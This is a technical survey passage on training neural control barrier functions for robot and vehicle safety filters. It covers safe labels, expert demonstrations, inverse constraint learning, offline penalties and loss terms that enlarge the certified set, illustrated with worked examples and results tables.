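Lagrangian methods adjust the weight on safety violations during training, raising it while violations exceed an allowed level. If that level is zero, the weight can never decrease, because violations cannot be negative. In the DGPPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that both fixed penalties and Lagrangian methods tended to focus on either safety or the task, depending on their settings.

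DGPPO needs no nominal controller. It learns a certificate from the policy's worst future safety margin and trains the policy to minimize a task cost. Training reduces the task cost where the policy satisfies the barrier condition, and reduces only the violation where it doesn't. An agent parked at a safe state therefore always has an incentive to move. In seven simulated environments with three agents each, DGPPO achieved a safety rate near 100% and a low task cost, using the same settings throughout.

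Some conflict with safety remains because the policy is a single network, so an update for one state also changes its actions at others. In one environment, a low weight on violations reduced the safety rate, while a high one slowed progress on the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with a low weight and double it twice during training.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) uses the epigraph form of the problem, which means finding the smallest limit on task cost that a policy can meet while staying safe. If a safe policy can do the task, this favors it over an inactive policy, which has a higher task cost. In simulation, the method was about as safe as the most conservative alternative and performed about as well as methods that prioritized the task and violated safety constraints.

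Choi and colleagues warn that a safety filter can keep agents from exploring and lead them to settle on overly conservative behavior. To avoid this, they train without a filter for the first half of the run, rewarding agents for following waypoints and reaching the goal. They then switch on the filter and gradually increase the required distance between agents from zero to its final value. This lets the agents learn the task before the filter restricts them, but the early training has to take place in simulation, where collisions do no harm.

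## Certified sets kept small by labels, demonstrations and offline data

The common remedy for an empty certified set is to label some states safe and penalize the network wherever it rejects them. The extra term in the loss is

Σ max(0, −h(x)) over the states labeled safe.

Like a required initial set, this term prevents an empty set from reaching zero loss, but someone has to choose the labels. According to So and colleagues, some earlier methods labeled only the initial states, others assumed a suitable set was available, and one simulated the nominal controller for a fixed number of steps.

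### Two errors in the safe labels

Labels can leave out safe states or include unsafe ones, and a simple rule can do both. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has a nominal controller that coasts, and a program labels a state safe if the vehicle doesn't reach the wall within half a time unit. It therefore labels every approaching state with p ≥ |v|/2 safe, whereas the vehicle can stop if p ≥ v²/2.

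The rule labels some unsafe states safe at speeds above 1 and leaves some safe states unlabeled at speeds below 1. From p = 1.2 and v = −2, the vehicle has 0.2 units left when the simulation ends, so the state is labeled safe, although the vehicle needs 2 units to stop. From p = 0.2 and v = −0.5, coasting ends in a crash, but the vehicle could brake to a stop within 0.125 units. In the usual window, the unsafe states labeled safe cover an area of 0.42, and the safe states left unlabeled cover an area of 0.08.

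No valid certificate can include the doomed states, from which a crash is unavoidable, because the barrier function h would have to turn negative before the vehicle reaches the wall, and the barrier condition forbids that. Training can only reduce one violation by increasing another. In an example from So and colleagues, the network certifies a set larger than the maximal safe set and violates the barrier condition.

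Missing labels harm safety less, but they allow the certified set to be small. If only the states with v ≥ 0 are labeled, the certificate that forbids all motion toward the wall satisfies every condition.

Labels that avoid both errors must mark exactly the maximal safe set. Reachability analysis can compute that set for small systems, but as So and colleagues observe, the same computation already produces a CBF, so there is no need to train a neural one. Using search to estimate value labels at selected states avoids part of this circularity. Another option is to use demonstrations from an expert who already knows how to stay safe.

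### What demonstrations can guarantee

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues worked out when safe demonstrations are dense enough to prove a certificate valid. They assume the dynamics are known. Each demonstration contains states and the inputs the expert chose there.

The method places a ball of radius ε around every demonstrated state, calls the union of these balls D, and surrounds D with a thin layer of artificial unsafe samples. Nobody has observed a failure in this layer, and its only purpose is to force h below zero at the edge of the region the data support.

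The proof relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much h can change per unit of distance. If h is at least m at a demonstrated state, it stays nonnegative throughout that state's ball as long as

ε ≤ m/L.

The artificial samples need a similar condition so that h stays negative between them. The barrier condition needs one too, with its own margin and Lipschitz constant. Robey and colleagues check the barrier condition with the expert's input, since one safe input is enough.

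Since h can't jump from m to −m, the method also needs a buffer between the states where it requires h ≥ m and the artificial unsafe samples. If both margins equal m, it requires h ≥ m only at demonstrated states at least 2m/L from every artificial unsafe sample. The certified set is then guaranteed to contain the balls around those states and can never extend outside D.

For example, a robot might control its velocity in a safe corridor from x = 0 to x = 10. An expert demonstrates states every 0.2 units from 2 to 8, always driving toward the middle and slowing down there. With ε = 0.1, D runs from 1.9 to 8.1. If L = 1 and m = 0.1, the buffer is 0.2 wide, and the inner states run from 2.2 to 7.8. The certified set must therefore contain every state from 2.1 to 7.9. One suitable h rises from zero at x = 2, levels off in the middle and returns to zero at x = 8.

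Changing the margins or the data gives:

| Spacing of states | Margin m | Guaranteed length | Greatest possible length | Safe length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 5.98 | 6.02 | 10 |

With the same data, a larger margin makes the guaranteed length much shorter. Ten times as much data nearly closes the gap between the guaranteed length and the greatest possible length, but it adds none of the 4 units that the expert never visited. More demonstrations therefore enlarge the certified set substantially only if they cover new regions.

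Dense sampling also requires far more states as the number of dimensions grows. The corridor needs 31 states, but a grid with the same spacing along six axes needs about 890 million. Robey and colleagues verified all their conditions on a two-dimensional problem. They also trained certificates for two drones avoiding each other, using demonstrations from people who steered the drones in a video game.

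Demonstrations that circle a safe area are also a problem, because the artificial unsafe layer appears inside the ring as well as outside it. Robey and colleagues proposed a variant that leaves out the samples in the middle of the ring. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the approach to imperfect models and camera images. Their certificate has to hold for every system within the stated error bounds, so a poor model makes the certificate less permissive even where demonstrations are plentiful.

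### Inferring what experts avoid

The artificial layer treats every gap in the data the same way. Inverse constraint learning uses knowledge of the task to try to distinguish states the expert avoided because they are dangerous from states the expert had no reason to visit. If a shortcut would have earned more reward and the expert didn't take it, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) formulate learning constraints from demonstrations as a game between two players. One player trains a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other then picks the constraint that most penalizes the learned policies relative to the expert, and the two repeat these steps.

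The second player scores well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by three routes. Route A is short but has a wet floor, and B and C are both safe. For the first task, the expert always takes B. The learner explores, taking A on 50% of its trips, B on 30% and C on 20%. If a constraint's score is the learner's share of forbidden trips minus the expert's, forbidding A alone scores 0.5, while forbidding A and C scores 0.7. The player therefore forbids C as well as A, even though C is safe.

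Using a learner that doesn't explore removes this incentive, but such a learner would take only A at first. Both constraints would then score 1, so the data would not favor the correct one.

Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring a single constraint to explain several tasks. Suppose a second task starts closer to C, so the expert always takes C and the learner takes A on 50% of its trips, B on 20% and C on 30%:

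| Forbidden routes | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| A and B | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The correct constraint now has the best average. A fourth safe route that neither task needs would still be forbidden, so this fix depends on how varied the tasks are.

Recovering the constraint exactly takes far more varied demonstrations than most datasets contain. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is unique if there is an independent expert policy for every state-action pair and the constraint lowers each expert's reward. With 100 states and four actions, that means 400 policies. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and instead prove that a policy trained under a learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe. That is enough for repeating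 the demonstrated task, but a safety filter needs a stronger guarantee because its nominal controller may steer toward states that none of the experts needed to visit.

Later methods choose or structure the evidence more carefully. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal states for which the expert's path should touch an uncertain part of the constraint. *ILCL* (2025) uses a similar game to learn rules about sequences of events, written as logic formulas, partly to avoid degenerate conservative solutions.

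### States doomed to fail

An expert who never hits a wall also never enters a state where it is too late to brake. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that avoiding the failure states and avoiding all states from which failure is unavoidable lead to the same optimal policies. Safe demonstrations therefore can't separate the two sets, even for a perfect inverse method.

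They also show that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning recovers the doomed states, which include the failures themselves. It scores each state by how much more often an unconstrained learner visits it than the expert does, so the score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, only doomed states have an infinite score, and the complement of the inferred constraint is the maximal safe set.

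Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They trained one constraint for an agile car and another for a sluggish one, then compared both with doomed sets computed on a grid. The learned constraints were similar in shape to the computed sets, and the sluggish car's forbidden region was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited.

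The inferred constraint can supply certificate labels that would otherwise require reachability analysis, but those labels are specific to one set of dynamics. Suppose demonstrations at the wall come from a truck that brakes half as hard as the vehicle. The truck's safe set covers 5.89 units of the window, so a constraint inferred from its demonstrations forbids 0.78 units that the vehicle could handle. Conversely, using the vehicle's safe set for the truck would certify 0.78 units from which the truck crashes.

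The truck's planner could instead treat the vehicle's doomed states as obstacles and compute when to brake. Qadri and colleagues expect extra caution in this case too, unless the faster system is so agile that only actual failures are doomed. But with exact sets, there is no extra caution if the truck's inputs are a subset of the vehicle's. Any state that is doomed for the vehicle is then also doomed for the truck, so avoiding it excludes no state that is safe for the truck. Extra caution does arise in transfer from a slower system to a faster one. To reduce it, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the inferred constraints forbid.

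In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) turn constraints inferred from expert demonstrations into certificates. They simulate a reference controller that ignores safety, label the simulated states with the current constraint and train a neural control barrier function (CBF) on them. They then run the reference controller through the resulting safety filter, compare its trajectories with the expert's and update the constraint.

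On four simulated systems, including a quadrotor, Yang and Sibai's filters performed better than two earlier demonstration methods and about as well as filters trained on true labels. But the test favored their method. The demonstrations came from the same kind of filtered reference controller, so the expert left the reference path only for safety. A human driver might also swing wide for comfort, and training would then label the skipped states unsafe. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that such deviations make the result conservative.

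### Learning the constraint without unsafe data

Inverse methods usually explore in a simulator, where the learner may violate the constraint, or use recordings that contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduced CF-KKT, which learns the constraint from safe expert data alone but still requires a known task reward.

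CF-KKT learns a dynamics model from the demonstrations. It then randomly perturbs the actions in a stretch of 24 expert steps and predicts the resulting trajectory. If this trajectory has a higher total reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as forbidden, because an optimal expert would have taken a better route if one had been allowed.

A second part of the loss uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If a small change to the expert's behavior would raise the reward, these conditions require the constraint to block that change. This helps place the boundary close to the demonstrations.

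Zhang and colleagues compared the two parts on five simulated walking and running robots. They measured the share of recorded transitions in a separate dataset that each learned constraint accepted:

| Robot and hidden limit | True constraint | Altered routes only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
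| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The altered routes alone produced a constraint that rejected everything. On average, it still ranked safe and unsafe states better than any other version, so the network had learned something about safety, but its threshold was too strict. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with this constraint, HalfCheetah had no violations and a total reward of −3. With both parts, the reward was 2,338, with violations in about 54 of 1,000 steps.

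The full method remained too strict on all five robots. One possible cause is that it raises the average forbidden score along a whole altered trajectory, even if only part of the trajectory breaks the rule. On Hopper, 92% of the selected trajectories contained a real violation, but a quarter of the states on them were allowed. A suboptimal expert would add another error, because some alternatives with higher reward than the expert's would then be safe.

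CF-KKT reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from possibly unsafe recordings. In four simulated mazes, its forbidden regions had an average intersection over union of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. In this comparison, each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions counted as forbidden, so the result reflects the shape of the region but not the method's ability to choose a threshold.

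### Penalties on unfamiliar states

A network trained on a fixed dataset of labeled safe and unsafe trajectories may assign high values to states absent from the dataset, and a filter may then steer the system to those states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adds a penalty on high values at such states.

From each recorded safe state, their program samples random actions v and uses a learned model to predict the next state x′ᵥ for each one. The penalty is the average over safe states of

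w_c τ ln Σᵥ exp(h(x′ᵥ)/τ),

where w_c is its weight. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum, so training pushes hardest on the predicted states with the highest values. If two of them have h = 0.2 and h = 1, and τ = 0.7, the higher one receives 76% of the push. At familiar safe states, the terms for recorded data push h back up. At unfamiliar ones, nothing opposes the penalty directly.

The penalty, which has weight w_c, has no lower limit. Subtracting a constant k from h everywhere lowers the penalty by w_c·k and raises the safe-label term by at most w_safe·k, where w_safe is that term's weight. The derivative term also rises, but if w_c exceeded the combined rate at which the two terms rise with k, training could lower the loss forever by making h more negative, and the certified set would be empty. In the main experiments, w_c was between 0.05 and 1, and w_safe was 1.

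Tabbara and Sibai tested the filters with several nominal controllers. In a simple navigation task where the robot's position was known, the penalty made almost no difference. Filters with and without it had no collisions and reached the goal in about 93% of runs. When the robot had to navigate from images, the added caution from the penalty cut the average collision rate from 14% to 1.3% and raised success from 60% to 79%. Without any filter, the robot succeeded in 95% of runs but had collisions in 29%.

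On a simulated swimming robot, the ordinary neural CBF raised the average safety cost from 1.49 with no filter to 2.34, where 1 is the allowed limit. With the penalty, the cost fell to 0.59, while the reward dropped only from 0.32 to 0.30. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since Tabbara and Sibai picked the best settings for each trained model on this robot. The results also measure performance on the task rather than the certified set, so they don't show how many safe states the penalty removed.

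A stricter approach is to label unfamiliar states unsafe. In-distribution barrier functions, introduced by Castañeda and colleagues in 2023, do this for states reached by actions that the recorded controller would rarely choose. In the simple navigation task, an average of only 5.8% of runs reached the goal with the resulting filter. The recorded trajectories lay close together, so states labeled unsafe next to one trajectory often coincided with safe states on another. Tabbara and Sibai also found that some thresholds for "rarely" made the network assign the same value to every state unless they retuned other settings.

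They then took this idea to its extreme by labeling as unsafe every state reached by a random action. On the swimming robot, average cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with a medium-sized network and 6.63 with a larger one. Stricter labels made the system less safe, apparently because nearby states had contradictory labels, which gave the filter little useful information.

In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) criticize conservative CBFs for substantially underestimating the true safe region. Their method learns a safety value from recorded transitions and evaluates only actions that appear in the data. Averaging over those actions would also be too cautious, because a state may be safe under the best action and unsafe under the others. They therefore use an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high outcomes. If two equally common actions lead to values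 of −1 and 1, the ordinary average is 0, while an expectile with a 9-to-1 weighting is 0.8. This recovers some of the lost safe states, but only those that recorded actions can keep safe.

### When unseen should count as unsafe

Suppose recordings at the wall cover only p from 0 to 2, and training treats everything beyond p = 2 as a failure. A vehicle moving away from the wall must then stop before p = 2, so the certified set can cover at most 5.33 units instead of 6.67. In every lost state, the vehicle is moving away from the wall, which is the only real danger.

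*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deliberately accepts this kind of loss. Its filter predicts the future in a compressed representation and measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the outcome as a failure and overrides the proposed action. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) argues that this can keep a system out of unseen regions that are not dangerous. It instead uses a form of statistical safety margin, adjusting the filter's threshold as prediction errors appear.

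That alternative requires the system to observe its errors, and in some applications the first error may be a crash. Suppose an unfamiliar route saves one minute and a crash is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. The route is worth taking only if the probability of a crash is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this by trial with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a crash, and an offline dataset contains no runs in that region. A high value of h there isn't evidence of safety either, because no data constrained it. Staying out is a reasonable choice, even if most of the region is safe.

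Caution is less justified if the system can gather experience at low risk. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), for example, learns a barrier during imitation, without action labels, safety labels or offline pretraining.

Counting unseen states as failures also works only if the system can stay within the recorded states. An air taxi that can't stop needs a loop it can fly indefinitely. If the recordings contain only straight flights between airports, every aircraft eventually leaves the recorded states. Every state would then lead to failure, and the certified set would be empty.

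## Training terms that enlarge the certified set

Labels and recordings limit the certified set to what someone already knows to be safe. A more direct approach is to reward size itself. Manda and colleagues write the goal as an optimization problem:

maximize the volume of {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, subject to the certified set lying inside the constraint set and the barrier condition holding at every state.

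In practice, some methods train on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation instead of directly maximizing the volume of the certified set. Others keep a size term in the training loss but replace the volume with a quantity that gradient descent can optimize.

### Why volume has no useful gradient

Counting the sampled states with h ≥ 0 is the obvious way to measure volume during training, but each sample contributes either 1 or 0, and a small change to the network usually doesn't change that value.

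For example, suppose h = a − x² and the samples are at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a = 0.2, the certified set is |x| ≤ 0.447 and contains three of the samples. Raising a to 0.3 widens the set by 22%, but it contains the same three samples. The count's derivative is zero at almost every a, so gradient descent on the count leaves a unchanged.

The true volume does have a derivative. Here the volume is 2√a, which grows at the rate 1/√a. For a general network weight θ, the rate is

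d(volume)/dθ = ∫ (∂h/∂θ)/|∇h|, taken over the edge h = 0,

as long as ∇h is not zero there. So the derivative depends only on states on the edge, which random samples miss. If the certified set is empty, there is no edge and the derivative is zero. Even the exact gradient of the volume could not get a set started.

### Replacing the count with a sigmoid

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, smoothed the count. With the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), their term is

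R = Σ σ(−h(x)) over sampled states.

A state far outside the certified set adds almost 1, and a state deep inside adds almost 0, so R is roughly the number of uncertified samples. Its derivative with respect to h at one sample is −σ(h)σ(−h). Gradient descent therefore raises h at every sample, with a pull of σ(h)σ(−h):

| h(x) | Contribution to R | Upward pull on h |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
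| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.00005 |

The term's gradient with respect to h is about 38 times as large at the edge of the certified set (h = 0) as at h = −5. If the samples are spread evenly over values of h from −10 to 10, the fifth of them with |h| ≤ 2 account for 76% of the total gradient.

The term sensibly concentrates on the edge of the certified set, where the set can grow. But it pushes h up as strongly at a state with h = 1 as at one with h = −1, although the state with h = 1 is already in the set and raising h there doesn't enlarge it.

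Unlike the exact gradient, the sigmoid's gradient can be nonzero when the certified set is empty. The sigmoid's derivative is 0.197 at every sample if h = −1 everywhere, but only about 0.000000002 if h = −20 everywhere, which leaves the network effectively stuck.

A network can also lower R without moving the edge of the certified set. Suppose 90% of the samples have h = 1 and 10% have h = −1. The average contribution is 0.315. Multiplying h by 10 reduces it to 0.100 but leaves the certified set unchanged.

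### A quadcopter balancing a pendulum

The main test by Liu and colleagues was a simulated quadcopter with a pendulum standing on top of it. The state has ten variables: the quadcopter's roll, pitch and yaw, the pendulum's roll and pitch, and the rates of change of all five. The inputs are thrust and three torques, all limited. The quadcopter must not roll over and the pendulum must not tip, which gives the safety margin

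c(x) = (π/4)² − roll² − pitch² − tilt²,

where roll and pitch are the quadcopter's and tilt is the pendulum's angle from the vertical.

The certificate starts from this margin and subtracts a square:

b(x) = c(x) + k·dc/dt − (N(x) − N(x_e))².

N is a neural network, k is a trained coefficient, and x_e is a state that the designer knows to be safe. A state is certified if both c and b are at least 0, so h is the smaller of the two. Because the square can only lower b, the network can remove states from the set but cannot add any that violate the original margin. At x_e the square is zero whatever the network's weights are. Liu and colleagues chose the upright system at rest, where c = (π/4)² ≈ 0.62 and dc/dt = 0. That state remains certified throughout training, so the set cannot end up empty, but it can still end up tiny, which the sigmoid term is meant to prevent.

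Training alternates between two steps. The first searches the boundary of the certified set for states where no input can keep h from decreasing. The second updates the network to reduce the worst of these violations, while the sigmoid term pushes the boundary outward.

To see how much the term contributed, Liu and colleagues varied its weight and picked certificates whose violation losses were within 0.05 of each other. They estimated each volume from 2.5 million random states:

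| Weight of the sigmoid term | Share of the domain certified | Approximate samples in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00572% | 143 |
| 10 | 0.00836% | 209 |
| 50 | 0.0134% | 335 |
| 200 | 0.0191% | 478 |

The volume rose by a factor of 3.3, which sampling noise cannot explain, since the standard error on 143 hits is about 12. But in high dimensions, a small stretch along every axis greatly increases volume. Stretching a ten-dimensional set by about 13% along each axis is enough to multiply its volume by 3.3.

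They also compared their certificate with two alternatives. One was a hand-designed formula whose parameters an evolutionary search had tuned. The other was MPC, with each plan required to end in a small region known to be safe. For the simulations, they used three nominal controllers and recorded whether the system stayed in the set after reaching its edge:

| Method | Edge states where some input keeps h from falling | Simulations that stayed in the set | Volume relative to the learned set |
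|---|---|---|---|
| Learned certificate | 99.00% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed formula | 78.68% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.87 |
| MPC | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set was about 54 times larger, but the condition failed on more than a fifth of its edge, so its size is a poor estimate of how much space is safe. The learned certificate is not strictly valid either, because the condition failed at 1% of its edge states. Liu and colleagues trained it with five random seeds and reported the run that best balanced performance and set size, so a typical run may be somewhat worse.

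The small size of the MPC set is weak evidence about the learned set, because it depends heavily on the safe region supplied at the start. In one two-dimensional slice, however, the MPC set was larger than the learned one, and the learned certificate had missed some safe states. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sigmoid term, which encourages growth only at scattered points and can miss parts of the learned set's boundary.

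On a toy cart-pole problem, where the largest valid set could be computed, the learned set had 95% of that set's volume. The corresponding figure for the quadcopter is unknown.

### Penalizing a fall below the previous certificate

The sigmoid compares h with zero. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, compare it with an older certificate instead. They wanted a reinforcement learning method that never violates safety during training. It begins with a safe policy that earns almost no reward. In each round it explores inside the certified set, improves its model of the system, and trains a new certificate and a new policy. If the certified set shrinks from one round to the next, exploration stalls. They therefore add the term

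R = average over states of max(0, h_old(x) − h(x)).

Wherever h has fallen below h_old, this term pushes h upward with a gradient of magnitude 1, no matter how far h has fallen. Elsewhere its gradient is zero. For a state where h has fallen from h_old = 5 to h = −5, the sigmoid's gradient would be only 0.007.

If R is zero over the whole state space, h is at least h_old everywhere, so the new set contains the old one. This condition is stricter than containment requires, because lowering h from 0.9 to 0.5 at a safe state incurs a penalty of 0.4 even though the state stays certified.

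The term also does not reward growth, since keeping the old certificate unchanged already brings R to zero. The containment guarantee holds only in the ideal case, because Luo and Ma give the term a small weight and estimate the average at the states where they search for violations. That search rejects states outside the current certified set, so a state that has dropped out may stop contributing to the penalty.

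The certified set can grow as the learned dynamics model improves. Luo and Ma train several networks to predict the next state, and the certificate must hold for all their predictions. Suppose that, from a given state, three networks predict next states with h values of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02. The state fails because the third value is negative. After training on more data, the values may change to 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and the state passes.

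In four tasks with a pendulum or a cart-pole, the method had no safety violations during training. Methods that learn from failures needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum. In one task, the reward grew as the cart moved farther from the center, but the pole had to stay within about 11 degrees of vertical. The certified set expanded round by round. Luo and Ma take this as evidence that the term works, but the model also became more accurate over the same rounds, so the term may explain only part of the expansion.

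*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) enlarges the safe set using only new data. It starts from a small set in which a backup controller can hold the system, then repeatedly collects trajectories that begin inside the current safe set and recomputes the set from all the data so far. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) assumes that the certified region grows in every round and leaves a systematic way of enforcing this to future work.

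### The objection to a fixed weight

So and colleagues object that the sigmoid term is nonzero for every CBF, even the one with the largest possible certified set. They argue that choosing the term's weight therefore means trading the size of the certified set against the validity of the CBF.

At the best certificate, R would still fall if the set grew slightly and took in unsafe states. This slope can cause harm, but a nonzero value of R alone would not, because adding a constant to a loss does not move its minimum. Whether training expands the set into unsafe states depends on how the loss penalizes violations.

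The vehicle and the wall show both possibilities. Let

h = p − v²/(2b) when v < 0, and h = p when v ≥ 0,

where b is the assumed strength of the brakes. The correct value is 1. In the usual window, for b ≥ 1, the uncertified share is 1/(6b). At the edge of the set, full braking lets h fall at a rate of |v|(1 − 1/b), which is at most 2(1 − 1/b) in the window.

If the loss is this worst violation plus w times the uncertified share, it equals

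2(1 − 1/b) + w/(6b).

For weights w below 12, the loss is lowest at b = 1, which is the best certificate. Above 12, the loss keeps falling as b increases, so training moves toward certifying the whole constraint set.

Many losses square the violation, which moves the minimum to 1/b = 1 − w/48. Every positive weight w, however small, then gives an invalid certificate. With w = 4.8, for example, the best b is 1.11, so the certificate overstates the brakes' strength by 11%.

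So the objection holds fully for squared penalties. With a linear penalty, a small enough weight is harmless, but a designer cannot determine the threshold in advance for a ten-dimensional system. The quadcopter results do not show whether the trade-off mattered. The main experiment used a weight of 150 and 1% of the edge failed, but Liu and colleagues suggest that imperfect training or a network that was too limited caused this, and those explanations are as plausible as the trade-off.

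So and colleagues' policy neural CBFs outperformed other methods, including that of Liu and colleagues, on a double integrator, a Segway and the F-16 model. But the two methods differ in much more than the volume term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight.

### Balancing two losses without a fixed weight

One reply is to stop adding the two losses together. Cao, Fu and Bayen (2024), in *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints*, keep them separate and look for changes that improve both. They use the same kind of certificate as Liu and colleagues, h = c − (N(x) − N(x_e))², with two losses averaged over the sampled states that are currently certified:

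- feasibility loss: the amount by which the best allowed input misses the barrier condition
- volume loss: (N(x) − N(x_e))², the amount the network has subtracted from the original margin.

They report that training with a fixed weighted sum of losses often went wrong in one of two ways. Either the volume loss fell to nearly zero and dangerous states stayed in the set, or the feasibility loss fell to nearly zero and the set became far too small.

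The update by Cao and colleagues chooses a direction that lowers both the feasibility loss and the volume loss whenever one exists. For example, if a network has two weights, the feasibility loss might have the gradient (1, 0) and the volume loss the gradient (−0.5, 1). Descending a weighted sum that counts volume five times as much moves the weights along (1.5, −5), which raises the feasibility loss. Cao and colleagues' update moves them along (−0.31, −0.46), which lowers both losses at the same rate.

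When no direction lowers both, training has reached a point that theorists call Pareto critical. Many such points exist, from tiny valid sets to large invalid ones. To keep training away from the extremes, Cao and colleagues define a band,

β·L_feas + ε_low ≤ L_vol ≤ β·L_feas + ε_high,

where L_feas and L_vol are the two losses. Above the band, the update works on the feasibility loss and on the excess over the upper limit. Below it, the update again lowers the feasibility loss but lets the volume loss rise relative to it.

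They prove that the certificate they want, with zero feasibility loss and the smallest possible volume loss, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other certificate improves one loss without worsening the other, but they do not prove that training finds it. The band must also contain this certificate's volume loss, which nobody knows beforehand, so they estimate it from a first round of training with a weighted sum. The final update also adds a small fixed multiple of the volume gradient to keep training from getting stuck. The method therefore keeps the fixed weight that So and colleagues criticized, though it is smaller, and adds three new settings.

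The value of the volume loss can also be a poor measure of the certified set's size. Suppose c = 1 everywhere between x = −1 and x = 1, x_e = 0 and N(x) = Kx. The certified set is |x| ≤ 1/K, and the average of K²x² over that set is 1/3 for every K ≥ 1. A certificate that covers 10% of the interval (K = 10) therefore has the same volume loss as one that covers all of it (K = 1). Gradient descent still enlarges the set, because it treats the current certified samples as fixed and reduces the amount subtracted at each. But the band uses the value of the loss to decide whether the set is too small.

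On an inverted pendulum with limited torque, the method's certified set nevertheless nearly matched the maximal safe set computed on a grid, and almost all certified states were safe. The weighted sum gave a set with many states outside the maximal safe set. A valid certificate requires every certified state to be safe, so the method reduced the conflict between size and validity but did not remove it.

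On a 12-state quadrotor avoiding a rectangular obstacle, the weighted sum's set had 14% of the volume of the Pareto set. The Pareto set also covered much more of the safe region in a two-dimensional slice where every variable except horizontal position is zero and the quadrotor can hover anywhere outside the obstacle. In one simulated flight, the Pareto filter prevented a collision. But Cao and colleagues do not report how many of the certified states in all 12 dimensions were safe, so some of the extra volume may be invalid.

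Drawing samples around x_e instead of along the edge of the set also cut training time from about five hours to 20 minutes. Training with the weighted sum became faster by a similar factor, so the sampling explains the speedup, not the Pareto update.

### Finding a valid certificate first and enlarging it afterwards

Another approach makes validity a hard constraint. Strong and colleagues train piecewise linear certificates, whose vertices are sampled states, in two stages.

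In the first stage, every corner has a slack, the amount by which its barrier condition may fail. The optimizer minimizes the total slack. If every slack reaches zero, the certificate is valid for the whole domain. The second stage fixes the slacks at zero and minimizes

Σ max(0, −h(x)) over all corners.

Like the sigmoid term, this sum is nonzero even for the largest valid set. The objection by So and colleagues does not apply here, because the optimizer is not allowed to lower the sum by accepting a violation.

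Keeping the constraints satisfied while the set changes is difficult because the barrier condition multiplies two unknowns, h and the local multiplier γᵢ, which makes the problem non-convex. Each iteration therefore optimizes small changes to both and replaces the product of these changes with an upper bound, half the sum of their squares. Any changes that satisfy this stricter, convex condition also satisfy the original one. Making no change is always allowed, so an iteration never makes the result worse, but the procedure can stop early at a set that no small step enlarges.

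Strong and colleagues tested the method on three two-dimensional systems:

| System | Iterations to a valid certificate | Further iterations to enlarge it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with inputs | 10 | 13 |
| Linear, no inputs | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no inputs | 12 | 66 |

Each iteration typically took 1 to 110 seconds, so the longest run needed at least a few hours. On the nonlinear system, the certified set was larger than the one obtained from a standard Lyapunov function.

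The second stage maximizes volume only approximately. Raising a corner from h = −5 to −1 lowers the sum by 4 but adds no certified state, while raising another from −0.1 to 0 certifies it but lowers the sum by only 0.1. If the two changes conflict, minimizing the sum favors the first.

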